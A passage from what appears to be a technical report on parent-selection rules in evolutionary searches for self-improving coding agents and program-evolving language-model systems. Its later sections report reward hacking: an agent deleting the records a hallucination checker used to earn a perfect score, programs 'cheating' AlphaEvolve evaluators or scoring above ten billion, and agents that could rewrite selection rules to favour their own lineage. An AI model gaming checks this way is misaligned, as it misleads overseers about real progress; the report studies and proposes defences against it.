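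There is a case for leaving broken children out of the count, since dividing by the number of children is meant to favour agents that the search has explored little, and broken children add nothing to the archive. But each failure still uses up an attempt, and the formula directs more attempts to the agents that produce broken children.

The effect is milder when some children work. Suppose two agents have equal scores, but 60% of the first agent's children work and only 30% of the second's do. If both had the same number of attempts, the first would have twice as many working children. Under the DGM's formula, the first agent's weight falls faster, so over a long run the second gets about 1.4 times as many attempts, and the first ends up with only about 1.4 times as many working children.

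### What a lucky score is worth

In MAP-Elites, a lucky score makes an incumbent harder to replace. The DGM doesn't replace working agents, so a lucky score affects only an agent's chance of being chosen as a parent. An agent that solves 40% of tasks on average, and scores 40% when tested, has a selection weight of 0.27 before it has any children. A lucky score of 46% would raise that weight to 0.40, an increase of about half, while an unlucky score of 34% would lower it to 0.17.

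Luck of that size is probably uncommon. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed the public logs of these searches and put the random error of a single SWE-bench evaluation at about 2.3 percentage points. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in six chance that at least one of 40 agents is overrated by six points or more. An error of 2.3 points is much more common, and it raises the weight of the 40% agent by 18%. The 2.3-point estimate comes from a run whose agents all scored close to 20%, and better agents may have noisier scores. It also covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, which won't reveal whether those tasks happen to suit an agent.

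Only a few agents get enough extra tests to correct a lucky score. On SWE-bench, a child that does well enough on the first ten tasks gets another 50. It gets 140 more only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. For the agent with the lucky 46%, the extra tasks would lower its score to about 42% on average, and its weight would be 14% too high instead of 49%. If two other agents ranked above it, it would keep the inflated score for the rest of the run. An agent with an unlucky score can't qualify for a correction.

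Under the Polyglot rule, an agent must solve more than four of the first ten tasks to be tested further. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each task will solve exactly four about 9% of the time. It then gets no more tests and keeps a selection weight almost six times what its 20% success rate would give. If it had solved a fifth task, it would have been tested further, and its score would probably have fallen.

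Two features of the search limit the damage from a lucky score. The division by 1 + *c* means that an agent with 49% too much weight has only about 22% more working children in the long run than an equally good agent with an accurate score. And as in aging evolution, the search tests every child afresh, so children don't inherit their parent's lucky score. But the DGM has no age limit, so a lucky agent can keep having children until the search stops.

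### Results and controls

After 80 attempts to produce a child, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Successful changes included a tool that edited part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a workflow that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

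Zhang and colleagues compared the full search with three restricted versions. The no-archive version always modified the latest working agent. The fixed-editor version kept the archive but had the initial agent make every change, so improved agents never edited themselves. The greedy version always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The Polyglot scores below come from a 50-task sample.

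| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Share of SWE-bench children that worked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed editor | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy parent choice | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

The no-archive version also removed selection, so its result is weaker evidence for keeping old agents than it appears. Each working child replaced its parent however badly it scored, so the search had no way to keep an improvement. The greedy version is a better test of the value of breeding from weaker agents. It scored about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench and eight points below it on Polyglot (four tasks out of 50).

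Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was fairly stable. The comparison with the no-archive and fixed-editor versions used equal numbers of attempts but not equal spending. On SWE-bench, the full search cost about $22,000, while each of the other two cost about $10,000.

The winning SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the archive helped the search get past temporary setbacks. The lower scores alone are weak evidence for this, as Chen's searches for faster compression code showed.

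Some of the improvements carried over to other models and another benchmark, so they were not just lucky scores. Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model in the best SWE-bench agent with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent using the same model. The SWE-bench agent also doubled the initial agent's score on Polyglot. The agent from the Polyglot search carried over less well, gaining only a little over one point with either of two Claude models.

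All of these runs used models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which the HyperAgents documentation lists with a date of 22 October 2024, made the code changes and solved the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks. A model that writes better code might break its own tools less often or gain less from a better editing tool, so the size of the improvement and the share of working children will probably both differ for current models.

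### How undirected changes can produce a rising score

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to compounding improvements. Writing a better agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also make better changes to itself. The fixed-editor version's early gains tapered off, which fits this explanation.

The public code repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine* links to the experiment logs, which let He look at individual changes instead of final scores. He first asked whether a change tended to fix the failure that had prompted it. The search picks that failure at random, so the parent's other failures can serve as a comparison. If the choice made no difference, the child should fix the chosen failure about as often as the others.

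Across six runs, 145 changes were suitable for this test. They repaired 12 of the chosen failures, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice had no effect. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen failures and 11.6% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test had an 89% chance of detecting a true advantage of eight percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

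The changes may still have been purposeful and useful. The instructions asked o1 for improvements that would help with any task, and a tool that fixes every kind of failure equally would show no advantage on the failure that inspired it. In one run, three different failures in two projects led o1 to propose the same change, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines without rewriting the whole file.

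In the full SWE-bench search, however, working children scored only 1.1 points higher than their parents on average, a gain too small to distinguish from zero with 39 children. A typical change fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. After allowing for noise, He estimated that the true effects of the changes had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so some changes raised the score a great deal and others lowered it by as much.

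Selection can turn that spread into progress. Suppose every agent has five working children, whose true scores differ from their parent's by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The best of the five will score about 7.4 points above the parent on average. If the search can identify that child and use it as the next parent, four rounds are enough to go from 20% to about 50%, with 20 working children in all. The real search had about 40 working children, but its scores were noisy and many of its attempts started from weaker parents.

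He simulated this process 2,000 times for each SWE-bench run, using the DGM's rules for admission and parent selection. The simulated changes had no effect on true scores on average. He took the spread of their effects, the noise and the share of working children from the logs.

| Version | Best score in the real run | Median best score in simulations | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
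| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The full search could therefore have reached 50% even if agents never got better at improving themselves. The simulations don't show that this happened, and He presents them only as a check that selection would be sufficient. Their settings come from the runs they reproduce. The match to the no-archive run is nearly automatic, because He estimated the noise by assuming that the changes in that run had no real effect, and then simulated the run under the same assumption. The model also doesn't explain why changes had such varied effects in the full search and almost none without an archive, when both searches began with the same agent.

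The wide ranges also weaken the original comparisons. If the simulations are roughly right, a second run of the full DGM could easily have finished below 40%, as the fixed-editor and greedy versions did, so the ten-point gaps on SWE-bench could be luck. The gap between the full DGM and the no-archive version is much harder to attribute to luck, and selection among undirected changes would produce it. This part of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds in a modified form. The search needs some way to keep and reuse its better agents, whether or not their skill at self-modification compounds.

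A more direct test of compounding is whether better parents make better changes. In the logs, the gain from a change did not increase with the parent's score, and it shrank as lineages grew longer. This counts against compounding but doesn't rule it out. A strong agent has fewer failures left to fix and more successes to break, so keeping the same average gain could require more skill.

### Do the rules select for agents whose changes work?

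The full search and the fixed-editor version differed most clearly in how often an attempt produced a working agent. By He's count, the share on SWE-bench rose from 43% in the first half of the full search to 55% in the second. In the fixed-editor version, where the initial agent made every change, the share fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, 75% of attempts produced a working agent in the full search and 23% did with the fixed editor.

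The rise from 43% to 55% could be chance, since each half had only 40 attempts. The evidence for a difference between the two versions is much stronger. With both benchmarks pooled, the odds of producing a working child fell by about 60% for every ten-point increase in the parent's score when the fixed editor made the changes, but did not fall in this way when agents edited themselves.

The archive's rules favour lineages that produce working children, even though a parent loses weight with each one. Suppose a childless agent scores 50% and has a weight of 0.50. A broken child leaves the lineage's total weight at 0.50. A working child with the same score cuts the parent's weight to 0.25 but adds 0.50, for a total of 0.75. If some agents edit themselves more reliably and pass this ability on, their descendants should gradually supply more of the parents. This would be an advantage in reproduction,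 since every admitted agent stays in the archive equally long.

He compares the pattern with the evolution of mutational robustness. Unlike a genome, though, an agent writes its own mutations, so a high share of working children could result from code that tolerates changes or from the agent making fewer mistakes when it edits.

There is no sign in the fixed-editor version that the code became more tolerant of changes. Lineages whose code was easier to change would have had an advantage there too, since their children were more likely to enter the archive. But the share of working children fell by almost half. Either there was no such selection, or it was too weak to make up for the code becoming less like anything the initial agent had been built to handle.

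Better editors are therefore the likelier source of the difference, but self-editing alone was not enough. In the version without an archive, agents also edited themselves, and only 32.5% of their children worked, the same share as with the fixed editor. That version had a single line of descent, so reliable lineages could not outgrow unreliable ones. We would expect this result if the archive selected for reliable self-editing. But the agents in that version also stayed close to the initial score, so the result fits equally well with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the full search chose agents that were better at coding, and that those agents made fewer mistakes in their own code.

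The logs therefore show a difference in viability, but not that selection for viability caused it. Having early and late agents each edit both early and late versions of the code would separate the effect of an agent's editing skill from the effect of how well the code tolerates edits. Testing whether the archive favours reliable editing independently of coding score would require comparing agents with equal scores and showing that reliability passes from parent to child. A run has about 40 working agents, which may provide too few lineages for this test.

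Selection of this kind could also discourage ambitious changes. In some SWE-bench attempts, the search gave the agent a goal written by the designers, such as handling tasks with more text than the model can process at once. Every surviving child given this goal hit the limit less often than its parent. But only 18% of those attempts produced a working child that went on to the longer tests, compared with 40% of other attempts. An agent that makes small, safe changes will have more working descendants than one that attempts difficult repairs, even if the designer would prefer the repairs.

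How much this matters depends on how often changes fail. As He points out, a search that starts with 43% of its children working can increase the number of working children by at most a factor of about 2.3. If a newer model produced working children 95% of the time, perfect reliability would increase that number by only about 5%, and the admission rule would have little left to select.

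## Choosing parents by the success of their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is less likely to choose a parent the more working children it has, however good those children are. Other searches choose a parent more often when its offspring succeed. Success means entering the archive in older methods from robotics and game design, and scoring well on tests in newer searches for coding agents. The difference matters because poor offspring can easily enter an archive when few other solutions compete for the same places.

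### The curiosity score

Cully and Demiris gave every archive member a curiosity score that starts at zero. It rises by 1 when one of the member's offspring enters the archive and falls by 0.5 when one fails to. The search picks parents with probability proportional to this score. The score is named for the resulting behaviour: the search concentrates on a region until it stops yielding new solutions, then moves elsewhere.

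If a share *a* of a parent's offspring enter the archive, the average change in its score per offspring is

*a* × 1 − (1 − *a*) × 0.5 = 1.5*a* − 0.5

The score therefore rises only if more than a third of a parent's offspring are admitted to the archive, which few parents achieve late in a run. At an admission rate of 5%, each offspring lowers its parent's score by 0.425 points on average. The highest scores then belong to members that the search has rarely selected, so the rule mostly favours them, although it was meant to reward success.

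Cully and Demiris compared the curiosity score with other ways of choosing parents on three simulated tasks. An eight-jointed arm had to reach every point around it, and a six-legged robot had to walk in every direction or walk straight with many different gaits. On the arm, the curiosity score made little difference with a grid and gave a small but significant improvement with an archive without cells. On both walking tasks, it produced significantly better collections. With a grid on the gait task, selection by curiosity matched in 13,500 rounds the total quality that uniform selection reached in 20,000. However, the fastest single gait came from a conventional search that bred high scorers from a small population.

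Selecting parents by this score also required access to the whole archive. When the search chose parents from a separate population of 200, it did poorly on the arm. Cully and Demiris suggest that curiosity scores change too quickly for a population that small to contain the best of the archive's roughly 6,000 members.

### Parents as slot machines

In *Monte Carlo Elites*, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) treated parent selection as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play next. Here each archive member is a machine, and the search wins when an offspring enters the archive. A member's selection score is

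*U* = *w*/*n* + λ√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the search has chosen the member, *w* the number of its offspring that entered the archive, and *N* the total number of selections so far. The constant λ was 1/√2. The first term favours parents with successful offspring, and the second favours parents that the search has rarely tried. The search always picks the member with the highest score, and a member it has never chosen has an infinite score.

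The paper calls *w*/*n* the offspring's survival rate, but in this report's terms it is an admission rate, because an offspring that loses its place one iteration later counts as much as one that stays to the end of the run. The same is true of the curiosity score.

Sfikas and colleagues tested the full formula and simpler rules based on each of its two parts. They also tried two ways of keeping records. One started a fresh record for each new incumbent, while the other kept one record per cell, so a new incumbent inherited its predecessors' successes and failures.

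The tests used a mathematical function with many peaks, an arm with 12 joints, and 60 versions of a maze-design task. For each rule, the table shows how many comparisons with the other eight rules it won by a significant margin. The comparisons use QD-score over the whole run.

| Parent-selection rule | Function (of 8) | Arm (of 8) | Mazes (of 480) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full formula, individual records | 7 | 6 | 318 |
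| Full formula, cell records | 4 | 7 | 420 |
| Admission rate only, individual records | 7 | 3 | 81 |
| Admission rate only, cell records | 5 | 4 | 102 |
| Rarely chosen first, individual records | 6 | 4 | 249 |
| Rarely chosen first, cell records | 3 | 7 | 344 |
| Curiosity score | 1 | 1 | 321 |
| Uniform | 2 | 1 | 155 |
| Highest task score | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On the mazes, selecting parents by admission rate alone won fewer comparisons than uniform selection. Selecting rarely tried cells first won more than three times as many, although it ignored how the offspring had done. The admission rate matched the full formula only on the function, where the search still tried every new incumbent before relying on its record. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying neglected parents.

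Newcomers have no such guarantee under the curiosity score. In a sample run on the function, the search had explored only a few clusters after 1,000 tests and kept choosing the early parents at their centres.

### How success feeds on itself

A parent beside empty cells has offspring that enter the archive easily. If this success leads the search to select the parent more often, more of its offspring enter the archive, and they may also lie beside empty cells. Sfikas and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop and suggest that it explains why their rules covered descriptor space so quickly.

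The sum from the first section shows how strong the effect can be. A parent whose offspring have a 60% admission rate leaves six times as many admitted offspring under uniform selection as one with a 10% rate, if both stay in the archive equally long. If the chance of being chosen is also proportional to the admission rate, that rate enters the sum twice, and the ratio becomes 36 to 1.

This advantage should shrink as the region fills, but the rules differ in how quickly they respond. Suppose parents A and B are equally valuable to the designer, but A started at the edge of the explored region and B in its crowded middle. The search has chosen A 50 times and admitted 30 of its offspring, while it has chosen B ten times and admitted one. A's surroundings are now full, so both parents have an admission rate of 10% from here on.

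| Rule | A's score | B's score | Further offspring from A before B overtakes it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full bandit formula | 0.80 | 0.55 | About 32 |
| Curiosity score | 20 | −3.5 | About 67 |
| Admission rate only | 0.60 | 0.10 | No limit |

With the full formula, B's score rises slowly while the search isn't selecting it, and A's falls. The curiosity score has no bonus for rarely selected parents, so A's failures must first cancel the score it built up when space was plentiful. With the admission rate alone, A's early successes always count, so its rate approaches 10% but stays above B's unless A has an exceptionally unlucky run.

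In MAP-Elites with exact scores and strict replacement, the loop eventually weakens because the number of cells is limited and each admission either fills an empty cell or raises the score needed to replace a cell's occupant. A's descendants may keep the lineage's advantage after A itself is selected less often, but only while they can reach cells that are empty or hold low-scoring solutions.

The loop could last much longer if it stays easy to enter the archive. If the archive accepts ties, a parent can earn a reward for every near-copy that replaces an incumbent with the same score. If the archive is noisy and re-tests its incumbents, a parent with erratic scores may produce offspring that enter on a lucky score, lose their places when re-tested, and make room for more lucky offspring. The lineage would then keep earning rewards without improving.

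Bad luck can also have lasting effects. A parent whose offspring have a 40% admission rate has about an 8% chance of producing five rejected offspring in a row. Its curiosity score is then −2.5, and it may get few chances to recover.

### Judging a coding agent by its descendants' tests

Entering the archive is a weak sign of success when almost every working program gets in. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) therefore judged coding agents by how well their descendants did on tests. An agent that solves many tasks may have descendants that never improve, while a weaker agent's descendants may eventually do better. The paper calls this the Metaproductivity–Performance Mismatch.

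Earlier searches relied more on an agent's own results. SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), always uses the best agent so far as the next parent. Its ranking gives half the weight to the benchmark score and a quarter each to running time and cost.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) takes its name partly from the biologist Julian Huxley's work on clades, each of which consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. The search can't know this in advance, so it uses the estimate

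tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests taken by the agent and its descendants

Suppose agent X has solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its three children have each solved 4 of 10. Agent Y has solved 8 of 20, its child 7 of 10, and its grandchild 13 of 20. Although X's own score is higher (60% against 40%), Y has the higher clade estimate (56% against 48%), which pools an agent's results with those of its descendants.

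HGM chooses parents by Thompson sampling, which gives promising but uncertain options a chance. For each agent, it draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve that is narrower when there are more test results:

Beta(τ(1 + clade passes), τ(1 + clade failures))

The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The multiplier τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the draws vary less as the search goes on. If X and Y were the only candidates, Y would be chosen about 79% of the time at the start and 99% of the time when a tenth of the budget was left.

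HGM chooses which agent to test separately from choosing parents. It tests one agent on one task at a time, using Thompson sampling on each agent's own results to pick the agent. An agent that keeps failing can therefore stop being tested early, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new working agent on at least ten tasks. HGM creates new agents slowly enough that their number stays near the number of completed tests raised to the power 0.6. After 800 tests, there are about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each.

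The clade estimate is an average, but it stands in for the score of the best descendant. Wang and colleagues respond that good agents get more tests and so count for more in the average. Failed tests limit the feedback loop, because a parent's estimate falls if it keeps producing bad children.

The parallel version of HGM adds another bias. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so an agent with few completed tests can look better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks before their success rates dropped quickly, with hardly any bias left after 50 tasks. Some agents can therefore be selected because of incomplete results, just as new agents with lucky scores can be in a noisy archive.

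### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of clade metaproductivity would be enough to make the same choices as the original, proof-based Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters, and that score comes from tests whose expected results do not depend on when they take place or what happened before.
- The machine knows exactly how the final score is calculated.
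- Searching for proofs is free.
- Every self-modification costs one unit of a known, finite budget.

The machine in the proof compares one parent with its newest child and chooses which to continue from. It can never return to an agent outside the chosen clade. The expected final score after each choice is therefore the chosen agent's clade metaproductivity, so the machine does best by choosing the agent with the higher value.

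Unlike that machine, HGM can return to any agent in its tree, and it has only an estimate of the true value, based on past tests. That value also depends on how the search will choose parents in future, because a lineage that gets more turns has more chances to produce an excellent agent. The theorem is an argument for what a search should try to estimate, but it does not show that HGM's estimate is accurate or that using it will produce better agents.

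### How well clade scores work

Wang and colleagues checked whether the estimate predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. To keep the result they were predicting out of the estimate, they excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant. For the DGM and SICA, they used the agent's own score as the predictor. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. In the weighted figures, predictions based on more tests count more heavily.

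| Search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

HGM had the strongest correlation in every column, although its lead on SWE-bench was small without weighting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predictor, because DGM and SICA used the same predictor but had different correlations, so the trees of agents affected the result too. Calculating both predictors on the same trees would separate the two effects.

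In the main comparison, all three searches started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. HGM's final agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task SWE-bench sample, DGM's solved 53.3% and SICA's solved 50.0%. HGM's lead over DGM was two tasks, 34 to 32. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, HGM scored 30.5%, DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%.

HGM used far less allocated processor time than DGM, 517 hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. But HGM also ran its tests in parallel and distributed them differently, so neither the time saved nor the small gains in score are evidence for choosing parents by their clades.

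A longer search with 8,000 tests covered all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from another benchmark not used in the search, the final agent solved 83, compared with 72 for the initial agent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, solved 82 with the same language model. The improvement carried over to new tasks, but these results don't show which part of HGM produced it.

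*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) tests Thompson sampling more cleanly, though it doesn't test clade scores in particular. It adds the method to MLEvolve, an agent for machine-learning competitions, and leaves all other settings unchanged. The new version did better in five of nine competitions, tied in one and did worse in three, which is weak evidence of a general advantage.

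### Descendants that score well or merely remain

Suppose one agent has 40 descendants that each solve 30% of tasks, while another has four that each solve 50%. A rule that counts descendants in the archive favours the first agent, and the clade average favours the second. Someone who wants a single excellent coding agent would prefer the clade average.

Counting admissions makes more sense in MAP-Elites. If scores are exact and positive, every admission raises the QD-score, either by filling an empty cell or by replacing its occupant with a better one. But a tiny improvement counts as much as a new kind of solution. In preliminary experiments, Sfikas and colleagues counted only new cells or only replacements, and neither change made much difference.

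Rewarding parents whose offspring stay in the archive for a long time would be riskier. Offspring can last because they are in rarely visited cells or got lucky when tested, and their parents would then be chosen more often for that reason. Lasting longer also doesn't necessarily mean that offspring help the search. Calamita and colleagues found no benefit from favouring deep lineages, even though their offspring lasted longer.

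Methods that score an agent by its descendants' test results differ in how much weight they give to distant descendants. In HGM, a test passed by a distant descendant counts as much as one passed by a child. *Beyond the Node* (2026), which describes a search for problem-solving heuristics, argues that a distant descendant may have little in common with its ancestor, so it gives less weight to more distant results. Otherwise, an early agent can keep being chosen as a parent because of one good branch, even if a new child of that agent would be no better than average.

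Descendants' results also take time to collect. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) avoids the wait by using a judge's signal to compare agents before any task evaluation finishes. This makes the search faster, but its choices depend on how well the judge predicts the results.

### Did high-scoring parents have the best descendants?

Further evidence comes from POISE, a system that searches for better reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to test 64 algorithms, starting from GRPO, a standard one. POISE's archive stores each algorithm with its code, results and a written analysis.

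POISE chooses parents partly by performance and diversity, and partly by a prediction of how much their descendants will improve. It trains the predictor on the average of

γᵏ × tanh((descendant's score − parent's score) / β)

over a parent's best descendants. Here *k* is the number of generations between the two, γ discounts later gains, and β sets their scale. The tanh function limits the influence of any one large gain. Because the formula measures gains from the parent's recorded score, it can favour unlucky parents. If a parent's score is three points too low by chance, every descendant appears to have gained three points more than it really did.

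The search selected three parents in each of 21 comparable rounds. In 11 of those rounds, the parent with the highest score did not have the best descendant. One round included algorithms that scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The lowest scorer became the ancestor of the best algorithm in the search, which scored 52.5, while the highest scorer's branch peaked at 48.4.

Those 11 rounds are not strong evidence against choosing by score. The top scorer had the best descendant in the other ten of the 21 rounds, and it would be expected to do so in only seven if scores carried no information. If the rounds were independent, chance alone would produce ten or more about 12% of the time. Xia and colleagues also compared pairs of parents from the same round, and the lower scorer had the better eventual descendant in 26 of 50 pairs.

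Scores therefore did little to predict which of the selected parents would do best. They may predict success better across the whole archive. POISE selected a low scorer only if it looked promising in some other way, which would weaken the link between score and later success among the selected parents.

Xia and colleagues also report that 43 of 62 selected parents eventually had a descendant that outscored them. They describe this evidence as retrospective rather than causal. Chance may account for some of these cases, since the best of several noisy results will often beat a single earlier one. A controlled test would give high- and low-scoring parents equal numbers of offspring and compare the results.

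An agent with successful descendants may not be good at producing them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues used runs of a DGM version that had been adapted by hand to review papers and design rewards for robots. From each run, they picked the agent whose descendants had gained the most, giving less weight to later gains. When these agents had to generate new agents for grading mathematics, there was almost no improvement after 50 attempts. The original descendants may have owed much of their success to the hand-written instructions for their tasks. Agents from runs in which the improvement procedure could change did much better in the same test.

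### Letting agents revise parent selection

The designer fixes all the rules described so far. *Hyperagents* suggests that agents could change them, since a system that can improve every part of itself should also be able to improve how it chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues explored this in a preliminary experiment, but their main experiments kept a hand-written rule like the DGM's to isolate the effect of agents' changes to themselves. The main results therefore show that agents can improve how they make changes, but do not test whether they can improve parent selection.

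A parent-selection rule that agents can edit could create a new form of persistence pressure. For example, an agent whose lineage already has more children than most could remove the penalty for having many children. Its lineage would then be selected more often, even if its agents were no better at the task. A designer could detect this by applying the original and revised rules to the same archive and comparing how often each selects equally good agents from different lineages.

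## Program archives whose scores can be gamed

A program can also get its lineage selected more often without changing the parent-selection rule, by exploiting a flaw in its evaluator, the code that scores it. This is a serious problem when a language model writes the programs and no person checks them before they enter the archive.

### How language models breed programs

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs by having language models rewrite them. OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of it, and ShinkaEvolve is a related system designed to need fewer attempts. The user provides a problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The search makes each new program by prompting a language model with a parent's code to produce a changed version.

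AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve combine a MAP-Elites-style archive with islands, which are populations that evolve separately and occasionally copy their best programs to one another. This separation is meant to keep one early high scorer from taking over the whole search. ShinkaEvolve relies on novelty checks and a bandit method, which belongs to the same family of rules as the slot-machine formula in the previous section.

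*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists OpenEvolve's official island settings. Five islands form a ring, and each holds up to five programs. The search takes 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score and 30% from the rest. After every 50 new programs, it copies the top tenth of each island to the neighbouring islands.

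If these shares apply to each island separately, the top fifth of a full island is a single program. That program supplies 70% of the island's parents, while each of the other four supplies 7.5%. If at least one program migrates each time, a program with an unbeatable score will spread to all five islands within 100 new programs.

Other parent-selection rules choose the top program less often. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules that pick a parent uniformly at random 15% of the time. The other 85% of the time, one rule always picks the highest scorer and another picks randomly from the top five. In an archive of 100 programs, the highest scorer would supply about 85% of parents under the first rule and 17% under the second. But if its descendants share its inflated score, the lineage can soon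 fill the top five places, after which it supplies at least 85% of parents under either rule.

Leleu and colleagues' method learns which concepts, such as a particular optimisation technique, distinguish high-scoring programs from low-scoring ones, and favours parents with the successful concepts. Most of its benefit came from learning which concepts to avoid. If the evaluator is flawed, such a method could learn to avoid the techniques that legitimate solutions use.

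### Why an exploit outlasts a lucky score

A program's average score after *n* tests is

average score = true value + *b* + average error

where *b* is the amount that an exploit adds on every test. A lucky program has *b* = 0, and its average error shrinks towards zero as the search tests it again. Re-testing does nothing to *b*.

Suppose luck raises one incumbent's first score by 2.5 standard deviations, and another incumbent has an exploit worth the same amount. A challenger with no exploit is one standard deviation better than either. The table shows the challenger's chance of winning if each program gets the same number of tests.

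| Tests per program | Against the lucky incumbent | Against the exploit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7% | 14% |
| 4 | 71% | 1.7% |
| 32 | 99.99% | About 1 in a billion |

When each program is tested only once, one that exploits the scoring can still lose to a challenger if it happens to score low. Averaging over repeated tests makes this less likely, so this remedy for noisy scores also protects the exploit from being replaced.

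When scores are exact and an exploit scores higher than any honest solution could, only an exploit with an even higher score can displace it from its cell. In the formula for an incumbent's expected stay, 1 / (*hq*), the share of challengers that win (*q*) is therefore zero until such an exploit arrives.

Exploits can also survive an age limit better than lucky scores, because children can inherit them. In aging evolution, a child that inherits an exploit gets the inflated score again, whereas a lucky network's children don't inherit its luck. Some edits will break the exploit, but the resulting children lose the inflated score and so rarely become parents. Selection can therefore maintain an exploit for many generations even if edits often destroy it, and it should favour exploits that tolerate edits.

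There is good evidence that useful text survives this way. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, ran 1,750 searches in which a language model improved prompts or short programs. In some searches, each proposal edited the best version so far, and in others it started again from the original. On the seven main tasks, editing the best version raised average accuracy on held-out examples by 0.238, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rules the model learned early stayed in the text while it worked on the remaining mistakes. An exploit could survive the same way, although the experiment didn't test for this.

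### Exploits that researchers have observed

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluator, but its programs often scored well without making mathematical progress. One user said that when they thought a search was doing well, it was often "cheating".

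A separate AI agent checked each experiment for known weaknesses before it started. It caught many common problems, but new exploits still often emerged during the search. Programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so users looked for exploits by examining the mathematical objects the programs produced, usually as pictures. Users often ran a short experiment, watched how the search developed, and then started a modified version.

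These accounts show that exploits are common and can look like progress, but they don't give a rate or trace an exploit from parent to child.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) never removes working agents from its archive, and in one experiment an agent that gamed its score entered that archive. The experiment aimed to stop a language model from making up tool calls and results without running anything. Each new agent attempted three coding tasks and could score up to two points for avoiding this. In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent, but it had removed the records that the checker relied on and had not fixed the problem.

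The agents couldn't see the checking code in this experiment, and exploits were more frequent when they could. The exploit with the perfect score may not have spread, because in the DGM's main searches an agent with a perfect score can't become a parent. If the same rule applied here, the exploit stayed in the archive permanently but had no children, and an exploit worth 1.9 points would have had more descendants.

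#### Excluding flagged programs from the parent pool

Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent reads each new program after the evaluator scores it. If this agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent. Vesper uses islands but no MAP-Elites grid. Coding agents write the programs, and they can run tests and read the evaluator's code.

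The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached about 2.636. Ishibashi and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker model (gpt-5.2-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-mini, both now outdated), with and without the reviewer. In some conditions, agents could also search a database of past attempts. The researchers ran each condition twice, and the best valid scores below are the higher of the two.

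| Model | Database | Programs per run with reviewer | Share flagged | Best valid score with reviewer | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stronger | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| Weaker | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the reviewer, the stronger model's highest recorded score was above ten billion. No program that packed the circles validly could displace that score, because the circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to about 2.88.

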